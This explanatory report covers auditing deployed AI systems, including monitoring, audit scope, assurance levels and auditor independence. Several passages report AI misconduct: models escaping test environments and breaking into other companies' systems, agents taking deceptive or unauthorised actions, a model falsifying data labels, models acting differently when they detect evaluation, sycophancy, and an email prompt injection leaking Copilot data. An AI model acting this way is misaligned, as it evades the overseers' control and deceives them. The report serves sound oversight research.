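# Auditing AI Systems After Deployment: Long-Term Monitoring, Auditor Independence and Evidence of Effectiveness

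## What it means to audit an AI system already in use

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own promises. Some audits happen before a system goes on the market. Others examine systems already in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, a social platform's recommendation feed, hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse, or a general-purpose chatbot. New York City and the European Union have required audits of certain deployed systems since 2023. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo audits from 2028, and six US technology companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

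Accountants work from a shared body of rules, but Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), found that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. This weakens the comparison with financial audits that campaigners for AI audits often make. For example, the US campaign group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026), likens AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large corporations, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The terms used for AI audits are also loose. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, uses "third-party assessment" in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. It adds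 that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what the assessors want to measure. Calling a system "audited" therefore tells readers little unless they also know who checked it, against what, and for which months.

### Audits, benchmarks, monitoring and investigations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models, usually before release. The score describes a model's performance on those tasks only, and a developer who knows the tasks can prepare the model for them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory because their software recognised the emissions test. An audit of a deployed system is closer to measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

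The line between an audit and monitoring is harder to draw. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system in at least partial working operation. A participant at one of the workshops behind the report asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report lists the question as open. The definition of an audit suggests an answer. An auditor uses the company's measurements or takes new ones, compares them with criteria for a stated period (the audit window), and signs a conclusion. A company can monitor its chatbot every hour without setting a pass mark or telling anyone the result. Months of monitoring can supply evidence for an audit, and an audit repeated often enough starts to resemble monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues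 deliberately combine the two. They want auditors to continuously estimate the risk that a system is breaking a limit, such as one on unfairness or unsafe output, and to state the uncertainty in their estimates.

An incident investigation works back from a failure to its cause. For example, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An investigator would ask how Claude got out in each case. An auditor would check whether the controls meant to contain Claude are working, even if there had been no incidents.

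### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine the system. Twitter's researchers did this in 2021, after users complained that the site's automatic photo-cropping favoured white faces. They tested the cropping algorithm on pairs of photographs and found that its choices departed from equal treatment by 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8 percent in favour of women over men. Twitter published the figures and moved to showing most photos uncropped. Staff auditors can usually see everything, including training data and the model's internals, but their employer decides which findings to make public.

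A company can instead pay an outsider, which makes the audit external but commissioned. The hiring-software firm pymetrics engaged computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its candidate-screening tool. Their checks included the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. They reported in 2021 that the tool complied. Some proposals go further and call for an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with nearly as much access as an employee.

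Journalists, academics and campaigners also audit systems without being invited to. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, then checked who faced new charges over the following two years. Among those who faced none, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and about 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues used a statistical auditing tool called AVOIR to confirm each side's claim under that side's own definition of fairness. The two sides disagreed about which definition to apply, and nobody had settled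 on one beforehand.

Uninvited auditors usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. However, they choose their own questions and don't need anyone's permission to publish.

### Why testing before release is not enough

A pre-release test examines one version of a system under conditions that the tester has chosen. After release, nearly all of those conditions move.

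People who use a deployed AI system differ from those who tested it. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had coaxed it into abusive posts. Ordinary use also varies widely. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers who plan lessons with a model and programmers who write software with it use the same product in very different ways, so a single average score may describe neither group. People also adjust to a system over time, for instance by trusting it more than they should, and their changed behaviour affects the data it receives.

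The data also drift. A model learns from past records, so its accuracy can fall when the population, the economy or the way clerks fill in a form changes. A deployed product also connects one or more models to servers, filters, databases and outside tools, and an engineer can alter its behaviour by changing a filter without touching the model. The developer may also retrain or replace the model itself, sometimes in an unannounced update with no public version number or date.

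Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Rao and colleagues note that AI systems can give different outputs to identical inputs, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. In August 2026 the research group Transluce varied the apparent identity of the person talking to a model while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the recognition harder for a tester to notice.

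Pre-release tests are worth keeping despite small average effects, and observing real use also has a limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected to relying on random samples of real conversations because they do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Only a test before release comes early enough for a fault that could do grave damage the first time it appears.

### Six kinds of monitoring

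Rao and colleagues sorted what can go wrong after release into six categories, based on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. They concede that the categories overlap.

| Category | What the monitor asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A fraud detector that learned from last year's scams misses this year's. |
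| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Claude to wrongly configured servers, and the answers got worse although the model had not changed. |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people who use it, and is its output good? | In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. |
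| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | In 2025 researchers showed that one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without a click from the recipient. |
| Compliance | Does the system keep to laws, standards and terms of use? | Someone retrains a model to produce child sexual abuse material, against its terms, and the developer is not checking for it. |
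| Large-scale impacts | What does the system do to people's lives in the aggregate? | A US health-care algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need, and so ranked Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. |

Different kinds of failure go unnoticed for different reasons. The fraud detector's decline may go unnoticed for months because nobody yet knows which transactions were fraudulent. Workshop participants repeatedly complained that they had no correct answers to compare a live system's output against. Faults in service are hard to trace when the logs are spread across many machines, and pop-up surveys about quality tend to draw replies only from unhappy users. The health-care algorithm's failure was perhaps the hardest to detect, because no single patient could have seen the pattern and there was no "incident" to report.

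The categories record what practitioners and researchers talk about, not how often each failure occurs. Workshop participants talked more about human factors, while the papers covered security more. Neither covered compliance much, even though it is what most legally required audits check.

### Who requires audits as of December 2026

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists decisions on hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering duties such as assessing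 the risks its service creates for society. Companies have published audits under both laws.

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to monitor their own products. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, but they don't need a yearly outside audit. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

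Three US states have enacted safety laws for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to assess their risks and publish how they manage them. The Illinois statute adds independent verification of what developers report about themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate outside audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

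Illinois will require audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer could therefore pass even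 if its model causes harm that the Act does not address.

Other measures prepare for audits without requiring any. Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified for the California measures, lists three as enacted in 2026. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the state's AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals for third-party assessment.

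The most immediate commitment is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
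- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

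The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract, even if no one has examined a model yet.

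### Finding faults and reducing harm

Whether an audit finds a system's faults and whether anyone is better off afterwards are separate questions. A researcher testing whether an audit finds faults needs some independent knowledge of them, for example by planting known faults and counting how many the auditor catches. An auditor who misses faults gives false assurance by concluding that the system meets its criteria when it does not. A researcher studying whether anyone is better off has to follow the people affected and estimate what would have happened to them without the audit.

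Whether an audit finds a problem does not determine whether it reduces harm. Twitter's researchers confirmed a bias and the company removed its cause, but courts went on using COMPAS after ProPublica documented a large disparity in it. Harm can also fall when an auditor finds nothing, because a company that expects an inspection may repair its system before the auditor arrives.

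## Setting the claims, the scope and the period of an audit

An auditor can test a promise only if some possible result would show it to be false. "Our hiring software is fair" can't be tested, because the company can decide what "fair" means after seeing the figures. Promises about AI safety are often just as vague. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. These tests check whether the model responds well to particular inputs. They don't measure whether fewer people come to harm, which is how a reader might understand "safer".

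In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety tests the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In Batalis's example, a laboratory test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. This does not prove that the treatment stops cells from making the protein, because it could instead make them break the protein down faster.

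To make the hiring promise testable, the company has to name the system, the people it covers, the measure, the threshold and the audit window. It might claim, for example, that between January and December 2026, version 4 of the screening tool, with the pass mark the employer used, passed women who applied for warehouse jobs at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. If any of these parts is missing, the company has some freedom to choose a favourable test. It could test a newer version than the one that rejected people, or report only its best months.

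Auditors should also settle these choices before they see any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can fit the test to the outcome.

### What an impact ratio measures

Suppose the tool passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the lower pass rate divided by the higher one:

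0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

This is below 0.8, the customary threshold from the four-fifths rule, so the company's claim is false. If four more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the claim would have been true.

In small groups, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1. Even with 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 percentage points about one time in ten if the tool treated men and women alike. The claim therefore also needs to specify a minimum number of applicants.

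The ratio also does not measure who would do the job well. An employer who chose applicants at random would score close to 1 over time. A low ratio does not show whether the tool tests for something the job requires.

People who never apply are missing from the calculation, and their absence can improve the result. If the wording of the advertisement had put off 40 of the 80 women who failed, 20 of 60 women would pass, or 33 percent, compared with 30 percent of men, and the ratio would be 0.9. The employer would now meet the threshold because it had discouraged women from applying, even though the same 20 women would pass.

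The choice of population can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the 200 applications were for two jobs, and the tool passes 40 percent of applicants for warehouse work and 15 percent for office work, whatever their sex. If 60 men and 20 women apply for warehouse work, and 40 men and 80 women for office work, the tool again passes 30 men and 20 women in total. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67 overall and 1 within each job. An auditor who looked only at the totals would blame the scoring instead of investigating why so few women apply for warehouse work.

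A long audit window can similarly hide a period of poor results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every month, and 30 percent of the men pass throughout the year. The women's rate is also 30 percent for nine months, but a faulty update cuts it to 10 percent for the other three. Over the year 25 percent of women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.83. The employer meets the threshold for 2026 even though the ratio was 0.33 for a quarter of it. Testing a claim about every month, or every version of the tool, would have revealed the fault, but each figure would have been based on fewer applicants.

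### Model, whole product or organisation

The claim must also specify the unit of audit. An auditor could examine the model that scores applications, the whole product with its filters and pass mark, or the employer's whole hiring process, from advertisement to job offer. An auditor who checked only the scores might find equal averages for men and women but miss that the pass mark falls where the two groups' score distributions differ most. An audit of the product alone would not show when recruiters overrule it.

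Auditors of AI developers face the same choice on a larger scale. Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that tests of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but that they are costly and quickly go out of date because people keep finding new ways round a model's refusals. An auditor who tests only the model will miss faults in the filters, tools and permissions around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model which refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still enable harm when software chains many of its actions together. Testing only the model can also overstate the risk, because good controls can contain a model that looks alarming on its own.

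Testing a finished model also comes too late for some faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

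An audit of the whole product covers the filters, instructions and connected tools as deployed to customers. But developers run many systems at once, including versions tuned for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly approve the system that behaves best and learn nothing about the others. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed elsewhere. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

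Brundage and colleagues therefore regard the company as the best unit to audit, and want auditors to look at its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. However, an auditor of a large company has to sample, so a fault in one product can go unnoticed. An auditor who examines only committees, release rules and lines of responsibility will miss most technical faults. Gomez and colleagues rate these governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, and rate audits that combine all the levels as among the most expensive. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has yet measured the costs.

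An organisational audit can be narrow in subject as well. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with how a developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models have the aims the developer intended. An auditor who examined only these subjects might find no problems at a company whose hiring product unfairly rejects women. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for a scope that also includes significant incidents of real-world harm.

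### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, assessed whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR asked whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR calls the exercise a pilot, and it did not set a pass mark, which a stricter audit would have done.

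Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR added its own tests, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks for measuring the agents' abilities, along with public and private reports of agents misbehaving. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic (for three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues) to test the software that monitors its agents.

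METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
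- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and a skilled attacker could defeat some of them.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

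METR acknowledges the report's limits. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and dropped out. Participants could remove or disguise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report.

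These limits weaken some conclusions more than others. The finding that a small rogue deployment was plausible would hold despite most omissions, because companies have little reason to hide evidence that makes them look safe. The reassuring finding that the agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment depends much more on METR having seen the strongest models and the worst incidents. Readers will learn almost nothing about which of the four companies is safest.

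### Testing the developer's own claims

METR chose its own question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or refute the safety claims the company makes. The design concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. A developer should be able to make four claims:

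- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. A single logged attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Clean logs would support it only if the claim about detection were also true, so evaluators need to test the detectors before they rely on the logs. The claim about strong tests sets no threshold, so an evaluator and a developer could disagree about how strong the tests must be. To check the claim about training, evaluators have to examine the training itself. Apollo Research has argued for outside assessments that examine intermediate versions of a model, the reward signals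 used to train it and the developer's response to warning signs.

Outsiders can also test a developer's written argument. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using an unredacted copy, a draft critique by Anthropic's staff, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

A developer who picks the claims for a claim-based assessment can pick easy ones. Apollo Research avoids this problem by publishing the four claims itself. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures and be free to widen the scope during the audit, because a company can technically meet a narrow commitment while leaving serious risks unexamined.

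OpenAI has agreed to a trial of the design. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, six evaluators will work inside the company for four months and examine one area for each of the four claims. They may tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work.

Four months is long compared with earlier tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that its staff had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, it also stated that it might be in a test. Because of that awareness and the three-day limit, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's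 alignment either way.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how far they can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor could sign | What could still be wrong |
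|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box access to versions of one system, and some internal documents. | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company hid. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. A partial view inside key systems, internal records, and interviews across the company. | The company's own test results held up when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release rules this time. | Faults in systems the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training, and sophisticated fraud. |
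| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything. | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, or compromised hardware. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections. | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them. | Entirely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. |

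A reader of an AAL-1 report can conclude that one system had no glaring fault, if the company told the truth. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, so the reader can trust the conclusion about the areas examined unless the company set out to deceive. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

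METR's exercise had features of both AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered company practices and had help from staff, as at AAL-2, but its window was a month and it accepted some of the companies' statements without verification, as at AAL-1. Readers would not have learned about the silent exits from an AAL label alone.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

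### One-off, periodic and continuous audits

A one-off audit is the cheapest kind and can answer a question about the past. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. There is little risk of such a visit becoming routine, but it gives no warning of later faults. A company that sets the date can also pick a quiet month.

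Illinois will require an audit every year. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the next audit will come an average of six months later with yearly audits and six weeks later with quarterly ones. Writing the report adds to the delay. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after its window closed. At that pace, with yearly audits, the public would learn of a typical fault about eight months after it appeared. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three new models could arrive between yearly audits.

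More frequent audits cost more and take up the time of developers' safety staff. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, four AAL-1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which might otherwise pay for one or two deeper audits at AAL-2. Regular dates also let a company tidy up before each audit. Unannounced assessments, which Charnock and colleagues list as an option, would make this harder. An auditor who repeats the same checklist every year may also miss new faults.

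Continuous auditing detects problems fastest. Automated monitors can flag a change in a system's behaviour within hours, and evaluators who stay at a company can check whether a repair has worked. Continuous auditing is also the most expensive arrangement, and it can become routine. Monitors record only what somebody thought to measure, staff may stop reading frequent alerts, and evaluators who stay for years may start to accept the company's habits as normal.

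Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment for frontier developers, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where this isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews plus a follow-up after any serious incident. METR prefers periodic assessments of companies to assessments of single models at release, at least for the risk that models pursue aims of their own. These recommendations rest on experience and on practice in other industries, and no trial has compared the schedules.

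Brundage and colleagues propose timing each part of an audit according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor a system's everyday behaviour automatically. They would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse when those changed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise lists new tools and significant model updates among the reasons to test again. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to count, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no consensus exists. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time re-approving trivial updates, but if it is too high, a company can go on citing a conclusion about a system it no longer runs.

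## Keeping the auditor independent of the company

A precise claim and a sensible schedule achieve little if the auditor has a reason to look away. In most commissioned audits there is one, because the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to call again next year. Laws and contracts usually respond by requiring an "independent" auditor, but that word covers several separate arrangements. A reader can check them one at a time:

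- Who selects the auditor, and can the company turn down individual members of the team?
- Who pays, and does any of the money depend on the result?
- Who can dismiss the auditor or end the work early, and must anyone announce it?
- What other business do the two do together, and do people move between them?
- Who chooses the questions and the tests?
- Who decides what the public can read?

An auditor can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a charity that takes no money from a company may still need the company's permission to publish.

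Existing laws deal mostly with financial and business ties. New York City's rules for hiring tools exclude any auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on an audit's result. But under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

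### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

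The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements. The market price often was not.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. The auditors knew that this would happen.
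- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, the audit reports were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce.

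Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This suggests that the old system's incentives were a bigger problem than a lack of skill or honesty among particular auditors.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants normally differ). Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

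The experiment tested all the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Central payment might do little without repeat measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save money by never visiting the plant. Repeat measurements might produce most of the effect even if plants still chose their auditors. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so the researchers could compare auditors before and after it, but they did not assign it at random. A government that copied only the central fund would be relying on an effect the experiment did not measure.

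How well the Gujarat result carries over to AI depends on the kind of audit. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A bias audit of a hiring tool comes close to this, because a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicants' records. New York City also has enough employers to repeat the experiment by assigning auditors at random to half of them. Audits of frontier developers are much less like the Gujarat case, because there are only a handful of companies, few qualified auditors and no agreed measurement for a second team to reproduce.

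### What shapes a factory auditor's report

Research on supply chains helps separate the effects of some of the measures that the Gujarat experiment combined. Large clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016).

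Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also recorded fewer when a member of the team had audited that factory before. Teams with less training or experience recorded fewer violations, as did all-male teams.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not know the true number of violations in each factory. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find less because the factory fixed what the auditor found last time. The researchers adjusted for differences between factories and countries, but adjustment cannot rule out other explanations as well as random assignment can. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on returning auditors is relevant to embedded evaluators, whose usefulness partly depends on getting to know a company well.

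The findings on training and experience also suggest that auditors need expertise as well as independence. An auditor who has no ties to the company and is free to publish may still miss a fault if they have no experience with that kind of system.

### Who tests frontier models

Frontier developers do most of the published testing of their own models. Researchers who mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, found that 68 percent, or about 353, were done internally by the developer. This count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a long outside investigation. The external share may also make developers look better than they should, because they choose which outside results to cite.

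Developers often compensate outside testers too. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Contract extracts in the same document show that assessors at the time needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts also classed the assessors' work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so assessors could not disclose these restrictions without permission.

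### The embedded evaluator agreements of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both offered outsiders better terms in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and after both companies had made promises, including by signing the White House accord. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic made its first appointment, the large consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same permissions as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's *An update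 on independent evaluators* (2026) names a third evaluator, SecureBio, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

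| Evaluator and company | Payment | Access | Duration | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, but free use of models | Internal data and interviews from August. Employee-like access for six people from October. | Eleven weeks for the first large assessment | Anthropic can redact non-public information. METR can disclose that it did so and whether this affected the findings. |
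| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly | Simulated attacks on the newest models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Five years of planned investment | No common standard sets what Accenture must report. |
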